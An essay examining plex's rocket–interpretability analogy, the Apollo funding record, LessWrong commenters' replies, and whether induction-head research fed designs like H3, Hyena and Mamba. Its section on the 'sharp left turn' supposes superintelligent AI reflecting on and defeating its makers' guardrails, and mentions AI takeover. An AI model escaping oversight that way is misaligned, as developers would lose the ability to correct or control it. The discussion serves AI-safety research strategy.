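# Does interpretability research mostly advance AI capabilities? plex's rocket analogy and the replies to it

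## What does the rocket analogy claim?

Interpretability research explains what happens inside a trained AI model. Most such models are neural networks, which are large collections of simulated neurons. A training process gradually adjusts the connections between these neurons until the network does its task well. Because nobody writes the finished program by hand, its developers can look up any number in it and still not know why it gives the answers it does.

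Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to identify the internal components and computations that produce a model's behaviour. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define its explanations strictly. They require an explanation to concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace the causes from one step to the next, and make claims that an experiment could refute.

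*The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a toy language model with only 512 neurons, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied to learn what the neurons did. Single neurons were hard to interpret because the same one would respond to several unrelated subjects. Combinations of neurons were much easier to interpret, and one became active when the text was about God. Researchers doing such work hope to find the circuits (groups of connected neurons that do one job) responsible for dishonesty, hallucination or bias, and then redesign them. But a chatbot that invents fewer facts is a better product as well as a safer one.

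Many interpretability researchers work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hope that the field will give more assurance about how AI systems behave. The paper's more than two dozen authors include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. Frontier labs also care a great deal about capabilities, a term that covers both what an AI system can do and the research that makes it do more or work more efficiently. Research that serves both alignment and capabilities is dual-use. When research done for safety also makes AI more capable, the gain is a capabilities externality.

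On 21 October 2024, the pseudonymous writer plex (2024) suggested in *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* that interpretability may be so popular because it is useful to AI labs. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk has long been discussed, and on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. It has three short numbered parts and six footnotes, and much of the argument is in the footnotes. A three-minute podcast narration released four days later left them out, so listeners heard the analogy without most of the reasons for it.

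### From Apollo to interpretability

The post opens with the fact that the space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. This puzzled plex until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. plex then asks how much more enthusiastic the Apollo scientists were because they could see themselves as part of a great scientific endeavour, and not as people helping their government to kill millions if it wanted to.

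plex suggests that missiles explain Apollo's budget, and that the story about science motivated people who might have objected to missiles. Neither suggestion requires anyone to have lied, and plex doesn't doubt that Apollo was real science. Interpretability could likewise be sound research by well-meaning people and still owe much of its support to advances in AI capabilities that those people would rather not bring about.

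The part on AI follows the same steps. Alignment "seems to be increasingly dominated by interpretability", plex writes, and adds "obedience" in brackets, meaning work that gets AI systems to do what people ask of them. This too was surprising until a friend explained what a lab could do with a partial view inside its models. And again there is a question about motives. Would researchers be as enthusiastic if they thought of themselves as building tools that labs will turn into better products, shortening timelines in the process? (Timelines are estimates of how soon AI systems powerful enough to threaten humanity will exist.)

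The two halves of the analogy don't match exactly, because the Apollo half explains a sum of public money and the AI half explains the make-up of a research field, for which plex gives no figure. A budget grows only when somebody votes for it, but a field can fill up with one kind of work either because somebody pays for it or because new researchers like it. If new researchers like the work, its hidden usefulness explains less of the field's make-up.

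### What a lab could gain from looking inside

According to plex, a lab that can partly see inside its models may find and fix inefficiencies in how they work, and it also gets better tools for judging proposed improvements.

The post calls the fixes "unhobblings", changes that let a model make full use of abilities it already partly has. In a hypothetical example, researchers trace how a model answers questions about a long document and find that a component that should carry a name forward from the first page loses it by the fiftieth. An engineer who knows this can change that component or the training data, instead of trying dozens of changes without knowing the cause or paying for a bigger model.

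Better evaluation matters because labs have far more ideas than they can test at full scale. They try an idea on a small model first, where the overall score may hardly move. A test for one specific internal skill might still show a difference, which would help the lab choose which idea to run at full scale. The post's only concrete evidence is an example of this kind of testing. In a footnote, plex quotes the developers of Hyena, a language model design, who used benchmarks from mechanistic interpretability. The rest of the argument is based on the kind of technology interpretability is, and plex doesn't list gains that labs have already made from it.

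As evidence about obedience, plex quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch in another footnote. Critch hates the common belief that obedience techniques slow the industry down, and argues that ChatGPT could never have reached 100 million users so fast if it had not been helpful. He says that for now, getting AI to do what people want "is the fastest way to grow the industry", but that once robots can sustain an economy of machine producers and machine consumers, there will be many ways to profit without serving any humans.

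This is probably the post's best example of alignment work speeding AI up, since a chatbot that ignores its users' instructions would attract few customers. But the example is about obedience. It applies to interpretability only if labs gain something comparable from looking inside their models, which Critch's remark doesn't address.

### Why plex thinks interpretability falls short

Interpretability research might be worth doing despite some capabilities externality if it were going to make advanced AI safe. plex thinks it will not, because of the "sharp left turn". Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, used the phrase for a point at which AI systems start to work really well in domains far beyond their training, including domains that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He predicted that their abilities would carry over to these domains but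 their alignment would not. A model might behave well in every situation its developers could train and test it in, then gain the power to act in situations where nothing they did ensures good behaviour. In his next post, Soares said the turn was likely to break many of the alignment properties a system already has, and reviewed current research proposals to explain why he thought the problem was neglected.

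The version in plex's footnote is about strongly coherent, goal-directed agents with superhuman intelligence. plex argues that when such a system becomes competent enough to reflect on itself and its makers' guardrails, the techniques that worked on weaker systems all fail at once. To plex, current interpretability work does not seem to address this.

People disagree about how much this claim can support. Soares wrote that he was "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it". In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities do, and attributes part of the disagreement to how much autonomy or supervision each side imagines AI systems having. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic, but someone who expects close supervision to last has less reason than plex to think that today's methods will stop working.

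According to plex, interpretability "could plausibly help" with systems that are only weakly superintelligent and only weakly aligned, and those systems could then do alignment research for the much more capable ones to come. But plex objects that the effort going into interpretability is far out of proportion to this hope, and that nobody plans to switch to the quite different research it would require. The field also generally lacks research closure, the practice of sharing findings only within a trusted group so that others cannot use them to advance capabilities. With closure, findings could be very useful for capabilities and still do little harm, but any lab can read a published paper.

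### The advice to individuals

The post ends with advice for people trying to avert an AI catastrophe. In plex's view, they can't rely on the organisations around them to point in the right direction, because commercial incentives favour channelling their idealism into safety work that labs can use. Many training programmes, plex writes, prepare people for jobs with large salaries and prestige, and treat these as a stand-in for reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). The post advises forming one's own views away from circles that commercial pressure has shaped, then "back-chaining", which means starting from a course of events in which the world survives and working backwards to what one could do to make it likelier, instead of taking a job because it has "safety" in the title. A footnote suggests asking who will cite the work as a further test.

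In the last footnote, plex explains how commercial pressure could steer sincere people. Humans copy those who are visibly doing well. Researchers in interpretability and obedience have more money, more confidence that their work is useful, and a growing coalition around them. The older alignment crowd does careful philosophy and mathematics but admits that it doesn't know what it is doing. Newcomers drift towards the people who look successful, without any lab manager having to plan it.

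This doesn't quite fit the friend's explanation. If newcomers copy whoever looks successful, interpretability could come to dominate alignment without ever making a model more capable. Labs paying interpretability researchers well, for whatever reason, would be enough.

### Four claims that can come apart

According to plex, incentives favour safety work that is "dual-use or even primarily capabilities enabling". Interpretability counts as dual-use if labs get some real use out of it. "Primarily" is a much stronger claim, which plex never makes about interpretability as a whole, and a footnote allows that some work in these fields might be good for existential risk. plex is more confident about the future, predicting that labs "will repurpose" the tools. The post doesn't use the word "safety-washing", which means presenting work as safety work when it mainly serves capabilities, profit or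 reputation. The term wouldn't fit very well anyway, because the researchers plex has in mind believe what they say about their work.

Taken apart, the argument makes four claims:

1. Interpretability gets its money and its people because it is useful for capabilities.
2. Interpretability really does make AI systems more capable, or makes them so sooner.
3. The net effect of the research is to make the danger from AI worse.
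4. People who want to reduce that danger should choose their work differently.

These claims give each other only limited support. Labs could pay for interpretability because they expect better products from it, and never get them. Or they could pay for it to please regulators, or because a research director finds it fascinating, and then discover that it helps them build stronger models. The Apollo example is evidence only about who pays and why. Even if missile money had funded every rocket NASA launched, it wouldn't follow that studying a neural network's internals makes it more capable.

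Real capability gains wouldn't settle the net effect either, because only the counterfactual contribution counts, which is the part of an advance that would not have happened, or would have come later, without the research. If a lab would have found the same improvement by trial and error a month later, interpretability brought it forward by a month, and that has to be weighed against whatever safety the research produced. People who favour differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, could accept that trade if the research advanced protection more than danger. Interpretability could also do net harm without any capability gains, by drawing able people away from research that would have worked. plex's complaint about disproportionate effort suggests this kind of harm, and it would stand even if no lab had ever benefited from interpretability.

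Of all the claims, the advice about careers depends least on whether interpretability does more harm than good. Someone might do best to leave a beneficial field if it is crowded and a more promising one is nearly empty, and might do well to stay in a harmful field if their own project is one of the good ones. Thinking for oneself, at some distance from people with a commercial stake, seems sensible even if interpretability does no harm.

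### What plex later made of it

In a later review of *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, plex calls the post an experiment in making one core point cleanly and judges that it succeeded. plex "mostly" stands behind the main claim, which is now that interpretability "is insufficient for saving the world and has strong potential to boost" capabilities. The review is undated but most likely comes from the winter of 2025–26, when LessWrong held its annual review, in which members reconsider whether the previous year's posts still seem valuable. The round for 2024 posts opened on 1 December 2025, and the results came out on 7 February 2026.

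That claim is narrower than the original. "Strong potential" describes what interpretability could do, and the main claim no longer explains why the field is so large, which was the point of the rocket analogy. plex concedes that commenters raised other reasons for interpretability's dominance and its harms: it trains people for ordinary machine-learning jobs, and labs find it easy to evaluate with the skills they already have. These reasons still involve the labs, so they offer little reassurance to anyone worried about commercial pressure, but they could hold even if interpretability had never improved a model.

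## Did hidden usefulness pay for Apollo, and does it pay for interpretability?

plex's 4.4% is about right, but it is NASA's share of the federal budget, not Apollo's. NASA peaked at roughly that level in 1966, according to Kiplinger's *Why We Think NASA’s Budget Is Huge (When It’s Really Tiny)*. Apollo alone took 2.2% in the same year, by the estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The true share was probably somewhat higher. The Research Service relied on an old table of costs which, as Dreier pointed out in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (2019), misses nearly $1 billion of direct spending and all the indirect costs, such as building the space centres.

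The armed forces also had a separate space budget. In 1960 it was $561 million, compared with NASA's $462 million, according to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. By 1966 NASA had $5.1 billion for space and the Defense Department had $1.7 billion, so almost four fifths of the growth in federal space money had gone to NASA. That would be an odd way to pay for weapons unless the civilian agency was a cover for military work. Checking whether it was requires looking at what NASA bought and what officials told each other in private.

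### Rockets and satellites

Steven Byrnes raised the main historical objection in the comments under plex's post. He accepted that NASA and the missile programmes helped each other, but doubted that the missile programmes needed most of NASA's work anyway. He pointed out that less than half of Apollo's budget went on launch vehicles, and that a similar amount went on spacecraft, which are not much use for delivering nuclear weapons. Even with the rockets, it seemed to him that NASA modified military designs rather than the military modifying NASA's. He guessed that the main benefit to the military was indirect, for example that contractors had steadier work and could spread their overheads over more orders.

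The spending figures support him. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the total at $25.8 billion, including $9.4 billion for launch vehicles and $8.1 billion for spacecraft. About $6.6 billion of the launch vehicle money went to the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the moon. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* explains that the rocket's upper two stages burned liquid hydrogen, a difficult fuel that NASA had never used before. Liquid hydrogen has to stay extremely cold, which is tolerable for a launch planned months ahead but a serious drawback in a missile that has to be ready at short notice.

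He also seems right that the technology mostly went from missiles to spaceflight. Atlas and Titan II, the rockets that put the first American astronauts into orbit, both began as missiles. But in May 1961 James Webb, the head of NASA, and Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, proposed developing large solid-fuel rockets for the moon landing, and noted that parts of this work might later have military importance. They asked for only $62 million for it in the first year, out of $626 million in new space money.

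plex replied to Byrnes that most of NASA's work probably had no direct use in war, but that NASA would have had a far smaller budget without its overlap with a critical national security concern. This is a considerable retreat from the post's claim about shared rocket technology. The government's worry about security now enlarges the budget, and most of what the money buys can be useless to a general.

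Jackson Wagner, commenting on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, defended more of the original claim. He argued that NASA's work on satellites and spacecraft had military uses, as its work on rockets did. Spy satellites helped each superpower check that the other was keeping to arms agreements, and other satellites watch for missile launches and nuclear explosions. Some ideas didn't work out. The US Air Force hoped to station soldiers in orbit but never found a good use for them, and the Soviets fitted a space station with a gun that they could aim only by turning the whole station. Wagner conceded that the human part of Apollo, with its spacesuits and life support, turned out to be pretty useless to the military, but he thought nobody could have been sure of this at the time.

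### What officials said in private

In 1961, Webb and McNamara proposed the new money in a joint memo to the vice president. *Exploring the Unknown*, a collection of documents on American space policy, presents the memo as the charter for Project Apollo. The memo distinguished projects that serve science, commerce or the military from projects that a country undertakes for prestige. It listed reconnaissance and early warning under military value and lunar exploration under prestige, and said that prestige projects might affect military strength "only indirectly if at all". If Apollo had a secret weapons rationale, one would expect to find it in a private memo signed by the Secretary of Defense, but the nearest thing there is a remark that the Soviet lead in launch vehicles might some day matter militarily.

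Four months earlier, the Wiesner Committee's *Report to the President-Elect of the Ad Hoc Committee on Space* (1961) had already listed ballistic missiles, military space systems and human spaceflight as different kinds of activity.

Another commenter answered plex that the government funded NASA mainly to show neutral countries the superiority of the American system. The evidence for this is strong. In November 1962 Kennedy told Webb, on a tape made public in 2001, "I'm not that interested in space." A minute earlier he had said the reason for the programme was that the Soviet Union had made it a test of the system. NASA concludes in its own account that Apollo was a political decision with a political goal. In a letter to Kennedy that November, since published by NASA, Webb wrote that the landing programme took three quarters of the agency's budget and would clearly demonstrate American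 accomplishments to the world.

Historians give a similar account. American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities* quotes the political scientist John Logsdon, who called Apollo "one of the last major political acts of the Cold War". There were military arguments for sending people to the moon, but Logsdon contrasts them with how NASA's planners chose a landing in 1959, when their task was to find the goal that would best explore the problems and opportunities of spaceflight.

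Kennedy also raised a joint moon mission with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ten days after announcing the landing goal, and proposed one again at the United Nations in 1963. He would hardly have made these offers if he had been counting on Apollo for better missiles to aim at the Soviet Union.

Another tape, from September 1963, is the evidence that fits the rocket analogy worst. Kennedy was worried that the public would soon see Apollo as a waste of money, and told Webb that they needed to claim a military justification "and not just prestige". He said, "I want to get the military shield over this thing" (Lindsay, *New tape*, 2011). This reverses plex's version, in which an inspiring story about science covers a military purpose. Kennedy wanted a military story to cover a project whose purpose was mostly prestige. Maura Porter, an archivist at his presidential library, thought his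 deeper motives were even less practical, and that he loved the idea of being an explorer. Her view is hard to reconcile with the earlier tape, but it doesn't point to a military motive either.

Part of plex's fallback argument still holds. In 1962 Apollo received the government's top national security priority for materials and attention, which only a few other space and missile programmes had. Webb told Kennedy that John Glenn's orbital flight might have helped him in the Cuban Missile Crisis by showing what American technology could do. Without the Cold War, Apollo would surely have received much less money. But "national security" here mostly means impressing other countries, and a moon rocket can do that without being useful for anything else.

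### Three lessons one could draw for AI

The history matters for plex's argument because each account of Apollo suggests a different suspicion about interpretability.

If Apollo had been funded for its shared technology, the parallel explanation for interpretability funding would be the one plex's friend gave. We would then expect labs to spend the most on methods that improved their models and to drop the rest.

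plex's fallback about security budgets has a looser counterpart. A company in a commercial race might spend freely on anything close to its main business, and a good deal of interpretability research might live off that money while contributing nothing to capabilities. The research would depend on the race without speeding it up much.

If prestige was the motive, then labs would be funding interpretability to impress recruits, regulators and the public. That motive is self-interested, but it doesn't require any capability gains. Such support may also be fragile. NASA's budget fell sharply from its peak in the mid-1960s, and in 1973 the agency stated that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no further funding. A lab that wants to look responsible could similarly lose interest in interpretability once its papers stop impressing people.

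The Apollo records favour prestige over shared technology as the reason the programme was funded. They don't show which of these motives labs have for funding interpretability, but they do remove the precedent that made shared technology seem the natural explanation.

### Does interpretability dominate alignment?

plex's other premise was that interpretability, together with obedience, increasingly dominates alignment research. Commenters mostly accepted that interpretability was popular. They included Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI who rejected plex's explanation for it. But nobody in the discussion gave a headcount or a funding figure, so "dominates" was an impression shared by people who know the field.

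A count would depend a lot on its definitions. A researcher who reads a model's internal activity to catch it lying might count as working on interpretability or on monitoring. Counting people could also give a different answer from counting money, because interpretability might attract a large share of new alignment researchers while labs spend far more on getting chatbots to follow instructions. Gao thought lab leaders find interpretability vastly more appealing than "weird philosophy", but vastly less appealing than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

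plex would roughly predict that ordering, since RLHF made chatbots into products and philosophy has not. But the ordering could also arise because managers with a background in machine learning prefer work that looks like machine learning. plex admitted that this might be the reason in many cases.

### Why researchers choose it

Gao's own explanation was that people can make progress in interpretability. The projects have clear limits, and researchers quickly find out whether an idea works. Most alignment research that might help with superhuman AI has neither advantage, and Gao described working on it as soul grinding. Gao thought usefulness for capabilities was at most a small part of the explanation, partly because interpretability had not yet made a major difference to capabilities.

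The commenter Jozdien, who had talked to a fair number of people entering the field, similarly concluded that interpretability offers cleaner problems and sounds less strange to academics or people who haven't thought much about alignment. Another commenter credited some of the early growth to Distill, an online journal that published carefully illustrated explanations of neural networks. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) had already noted in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that the work suits ordinary academic venues because it is less speculative than other safety research and overlaps with established fields.

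These explanations compete with plex's because they would work equally well if interpretability had no commercial value. plex agreed that the effect Jozdien described was real and large, and said it would be easy to become convinced that it was the main cause, in which case the friend's explanation would explain little.

One complication, which Jozdien also mentioned, is that the features that make interpretability attractive probably go together with usefulness for capabilities. A problem that is clean, measurable and respectable in machine learning is more likely to produce something an engineer can use. In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, an academic at the University of Melbourne said that colleagues persuaded to work on alignment would choose whatever was interesting or high-status, and so would gravitate towards dual-use work. The academic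 still considered this an improvement on what they were doing. Another commenter was more worried, because capabilities researchers will give the most prestige to whatever helps them. So a field could drift towards dual-use research even if no lab paid to steer it. I think this weaker version of plex's claim is more believable.

Tractability may also be a bad reason to choose a problem. Gao often argues that alignment researchers are looking for their keys under the streetlight because they can see there, though they lost them elsewhere. On this view, more people should work out how to make progress on the badly defined problems with poor feedback. Another commenter agreed, and found it strange to think that people will simply track all the thoughts of a superintelligent system. The commenter added that alignment proposals often assume excellent interpretability tools will exist, so better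 tools look like progress on almost any plan, and few people have to ask whether the whole plan would work.

The streetlight objection leads to much the same complaint as plex's, that too much effort goes into interpretability, but it doesn't depend on commercial pressure and could be true even of a field with no companies in it. In Hobbhahn and Chan's post, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, put the same observation more hopefully, saying that the problem is very hard but offers many places to make progress. Whether that is a reason to join the field depends on whether the progress leads to anything important.

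### Careers and hiring

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the main commercial incentive was the researchers' skills. He argued that mechanistic interpretability is the alignment research that best prepares people for ordinary machine-learning jobs, which pay extremely well. He was quite confident that a non-trivial fraction of young alignment researchers choose it partly for that reason. In his view, labs know how to judge the work, and it fits their existing arrangements for hiring junior staff. He suspected that labs also see these recruits as more likely to move to capabilities later.

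Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found it plausible that people go into interpretability to build skills and then move on. But he said this was a very different argument from plex's, with different implications. He doubted that anyone at Google DeepMind hires interpretability researchers hoping to convert them, though he thought this might be an explicit motive for junior hiring on Anthropic's interpretability team. Habryka replied that DeepMind would still be less willing to let its staff mentor newcomers if machine-learning researchers didn't respect the results.

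Someone else asked Habryka why the causation couldn't run the other way, with people who already like machine-learning engineering drifting into interpretability. It probably runs both ways. In either case, on Habryka's account, any harm would come from what the researchers do next rather than from their findings.

### Why labs pay

Greenblatt was sympathetic to a broad version of plex's suspicion, that much of the safety work at AI companies may well happen for commercial reasons and do little to prevent an AI takeover. But he was quite sceptical that mechanistic interpretability in particular gets much more money because it is a good commercial bet. He guessed that the direct commercial case accounts for less than half the funding of company teams focused on existential risk. Other benefits, such as a better reputation and an easier time with regulators, might explain some of the rest.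 He based this on personal experience and on what such teams tend to work on, and gave no figures.

Another commenter doubted the commercial case for interpretability, arguing that developing a reliable method and running it on a large model is expensive, and that engineers can often guess without it which training data will help on a given test. Investors have since backed Goodfire, a company built around interpretability, so at least some of them see a commercial case.

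Gao thought that real but hard-to-trace benefits, such as a better general understanding of neural networks, were unlikely to explain much of why labs fund interpretability. He argued that the more incentives shape an organisation, the more one should expect it to neglect benefits that are large but diffuse. Ben Pace, who works with Habryka on LessWrong, replied that following incentives doesn't make a company short-sighted. Successful companies often spend on things that bring returns only years later, and an AI company could see safety research as an investment in dealing with future problems. More cynically, Pace suggested, it could also be a worthwhile way to attract talent and look responsible. Gao answered that even very good leaders have exceptional vision about only a few things, and that everything else goes back to following local incentives.

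Pace's reply shows that a lab could fund interpretability for capability gains it doesn't expect for years. That makes plex's explanation possible, but it doesn't show that the explanation is likely, because a lab that patient could equally be funding interpretability for safety.

LessWrong users argued about Anthropic in April 2023, under Hobbhahn and Chan's post. One guessed that the company's interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights that would help with capabilities, and said that looking at a whole organisation's incentives had worked better than looking at a single team's. Another said they would be surprised if managers were setting research priorities or targets on that basis, and thought the team probably had nearly full autonomy, with any influence coming through hiring and culture. The first user then described a softer pressure, which was wanting to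 do work that excites colleagues who are most excited by better models. This user thought it probably wasn't the main pressure on the team but was likely to be substantial.

By the end, the two held fairly close views. Neither was claiming that a company pays for interpretability as a disguised capabilities programme. Soft pressure could still affect which projects a team picks, and the researchers might hardly notice. Greenblatt described something similar among people who care about existential risk, some of whom reason that their work will get more support if it is useful to the company.

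That is close to what Kennedy was doing with his military shield. A researcher who wants to understand neural networks for safety's sake has good reason to tell a manager that the results will improve the product. When usefulness wins support, people will promise it whether or not they can deliver it. Some say openly that interpretability ought to improve products. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, urges researchers to seek methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, though it admits that this could narrow the field.

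## What has interpretability contributed to capabilities and to safety?

In October 2024, Leo Gao wrote in a comment on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* that nobody had yet used interpretability to make "any major counterfactual contribution to capabilities". Gao added that a paper introducing a new technique shouldn't be the main evidence that the technique is any good.

The verdict is two years old and covers only major gains that depended on interpretability. It is compatible with many citations, some borrowed ideas and even a few measured improvements, so a list of capabilities papers that mention interpretability wouldn't refute it.

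### What an induction head does

The best-documented case starts with research at Anthropic on how language models pick up patterns from their input text. Most of these models are Transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and use a mechanism called attention to fetch information from earlier tokens. Each attention layer has several heads, which fetch different information.

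Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of heads that continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Green", and a page later the model reaches "Mrs" again. A head in an earlier layer has already copied information about each token into the one after it, so "Green" carries information about "Mrs". The second head, the induction head, uses that information to locate "Green" and makes it more likely as the next word. This doesn't depend on the particular name, and the researchers identified these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens.

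The researchers suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict text better as it sees more of it. In the models they followed through training, the heads formed early, at the same time as in-context learning suddenly improved. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of this ability, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. The researchers were motivated by safety, and hoped that understanding a model's internal structures would help people anticipate problems in more powerful models.

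### The designs that cited it

Attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 65,536 tokens, roughly a short novel, is eight times as long as one of 8,192 tokens, roughly a long article, but takes 64 times as much computation. Some alternatives need computation that grows with n log n, where n is the number of tokens, so the same increase in length takes only about ten times as much: (65,536 × 16) ÷ (8,192 × 13) ≈ 9.8, using base-2 logarithms.

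State space models are one family of alternatives to Transformers that need less computation. They keep a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at every token, but in 2022 they still predicted language worse than Transformers did. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small exercises to investigate why. They cited the Anthropic paper for the idea that the skills tested underlie in-context learning. In one exercise, a model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In the other, called associative recall, it read pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and then had to give the number that went with "a". A Transformer-style model solved both. S4D, an existing state space model, scored 35.6% on the first and 86% on the second, where guessing would have scored 5% and 25%.

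These failures suggested to the researchers that state space models were bad at recalling what came after a particular event and at comparing tokens far apart. Their new layer, H3, has one component that keeps recent tokens and another that can store information for the rest of the text. It compares tokens by multiplying signals together. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the exercises.

H3 also predicted ordinary web text better than S4D. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 21.0, compared with 24.9 for S4D and 20.6 for a Transformer of similar size. The link to interpretability is substantive, because exercises that the researchers connected with induction heads revealed a weakness, and a design that fixed it predicted real text better.

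The best result came from a hybrid that kept two ordinary attention layers and reached 19.6, a full point better than the Transformer. But Gated State Spaces, an existing design that had done badly on both exercises, reached 19.8 when it also had two attention layers, so most of the hybrid's lead over the Transformer didn't depend on the new layer. Some of H3's speed also came from a separate method for running state space models efficiently on graphics chips, which was unrelated to induction heads.

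Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) went further in the same direction in *Hyena Hierarchy*, which plex quotes in a footnote. They took induction and recall as "mechanistic interpretability benchmarks", added harder versions with larger vocabularies, and used the results to guide their design. At 335 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), Hyena matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation on texts of about 2,000 tokens. Its replacement for attention ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention at about 8,000 tokens, and 100 times as fast at about 64,000. The measured gains are substantial, but the language models were far smaller than commercial ones.

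Mamba, the most successful of the three designs, drew less directly on interpretability. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) named induction heads as one of the exercises behind their intuition that a model should select, token by token, what to keep in its running summary and what to ignore. The computation Mamba needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text. It generated text five times as fast as Transformers of similar size, and a three-billion-parameter version matched Transformers twice its size.

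### A harder recall test

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of these designs on a harder form of associative recall. Each model read 32 pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols and then had to complete one of them. At its best, the Transformer gave the correct answer a probability of 100%. Based, a later design shaped partly by recall tests, reached 98.9%, and Mamba reached 90.3%. Hyena reached 29.9%, and H3 never exceeded 2%.

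So H3 failed at the skill its designers had built it for, probably because the 2022 exercise was too easy. The exercise used only ten symbols and sequences of 20 tokens. Gao's warning about papers that introduce new techniques seems justified here. H3 did predict web text better, but its near-perfect recall score was weak evidence of how it would perform with a larger vocabulary.

The researchers also checked how each design solved the task. They corrupted the first half of the relevant pair, which ruined the answer, and then restored the model's original internal values one position at a time to see which positions held the missing information. The Transformer and Based had stored the link between the two halves at the second half, as expected if they used an induction head. Mamba made the link with a short convolution, a small component that mixes each token with the few before it. When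 the researchers removed it, Mamba couldn't learn the task.

Gu and Dao had used induction heads to motivate Mamba's selection mechanism, but a short convolution was doing the linking. H3's component for recent tokens is also a kind of short convolution, and Mamba builds on H3's layout, so interpretability may have influenced Mamba more through H3 than through the selection mechanism that Gu and Dao emphasised. However, they describe that part of H3 as a standard local convolution, so interpretability was hardly needed to discover it.

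The experiment illustrates plex's suggestion that interpretability helps labs judge proposed improvements. Accuracy scores alone would have shown that Mamba was good at recall, but not which component a designer must keep. The models were tiny, though, so a lab would still have to test whether the finding holds at full scale.

### How much credit interpretability deserves

Lawrence Chan, who wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* with Marius Hobbhahn, has changed position somewhat on this line of work. They wrote the post partly because people in AI safety had worried that H3 was a capabilities advance resulting from interpretability. Chan said in a discussion of H3 that researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, but that none of those advances had contributed to the best models. Chan cited the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's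 observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs based on human knowledge.

After reading the Mamba paper, Chan called this line of work the strongest argument that mechanistic interpretability has concrete capabilities externalities. Chan also said that an earlier argument, that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models, now felt substantially weaker.

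Even so, Chan didn't think interpretability deserved much of the credit for Mamba. People had long studied how models perform toy tasks, and Gu and Dao hadn't used the Anthropic paper's measure of induction. The history supports Chan, since Arora and colleagues trace the use of associative recall as a test for neural networks to work from 2014 to 2016, well before anyone had described an induction head. Another commenter could imagine state space models reaching the same point without mechanistic interpretability. The Anthropic paper's most likely contribution was to draw attention to an old test at a useful moment, which brought some of these designs forward a little.

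Whether that matters much depends on who uses the designs. In 2025, Arora and colleagues still described Transformers with ordinary attention as dominant, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls the Transformer the predominant framework for state-of-the-art models. But IBM's Granite 4.0 and some of Nvidia's Nemotron models combine Mamba layers with attention, much as the H3 hybrid combined its own layers with attention. These aren't the most capable models on the market, but they are serious products, so the old reassurance that nothing from this line of research would ever reach one no longer holds.

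### Influence that leaves no citation

Oliver Habryka doubted Gao's verdict for a different reason. He pointed to the earlier explanations of neural networks by Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher behind the induction heads paper, which had reached a huge number of people. Habryka thought they had shaped how those people picture deep learning, and so Olah had probably contributed to a lot of decisions that improved capabilities. He compared this with a favourite linear algebra textbook. Nobody can name an AI advance that came from it, but he thought it would be odd if the many good researchers who learned from it had got nothing out of it.

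Gao agreed that such effects are hard to attribute but wasn't convinced that intuitions from interpretability had helped much. It seemed to Gao that the most important ones came from elsewhere, and Gao asked for an example of interpretability work that had changed how people think about capabilities.

LessWrong users had already tried to put odds on something similar in 2023. One argued that Olah's work must be useful to engineers because so many university courses assign it. Another replied that instructors like material that is interesting and well presented, and proposed surveying good machine-learning engineers on the best things to read to get better at their job. This user offered an even bet that no interpretability piece by Olah would be among the ten most mentioned, and thought the true odds of that were about four to one in favor. The first user wouldn't bet at even odds, because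 the top ten is a high bar, but would at two to one.

One of them gave Olah about a 20% chance of making the list and the other gave him at least 33%, a fairly small gap after such a long argument. The survey wouldn't have settled the matter anyway, because engineers can love an explanation that never changes what they build, and they can pick up an idea from colleagues without having read the original.

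### Improving the models that already exist

Interpretability can also help capabilities without leading to a new architecture. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, published in August 2025, Christopher Potts of Stanford University argues that it has already led to many clear improvements. In one of his examples, from 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for tracing what an image classifier was responding to, and used it to find a classifier that was then among the best in the world. Potts also credits induction heads with leading to better state space models, naming Based and H3. He co-authored the harder recall test, which supports his claim about Based much better than his claim about H3.

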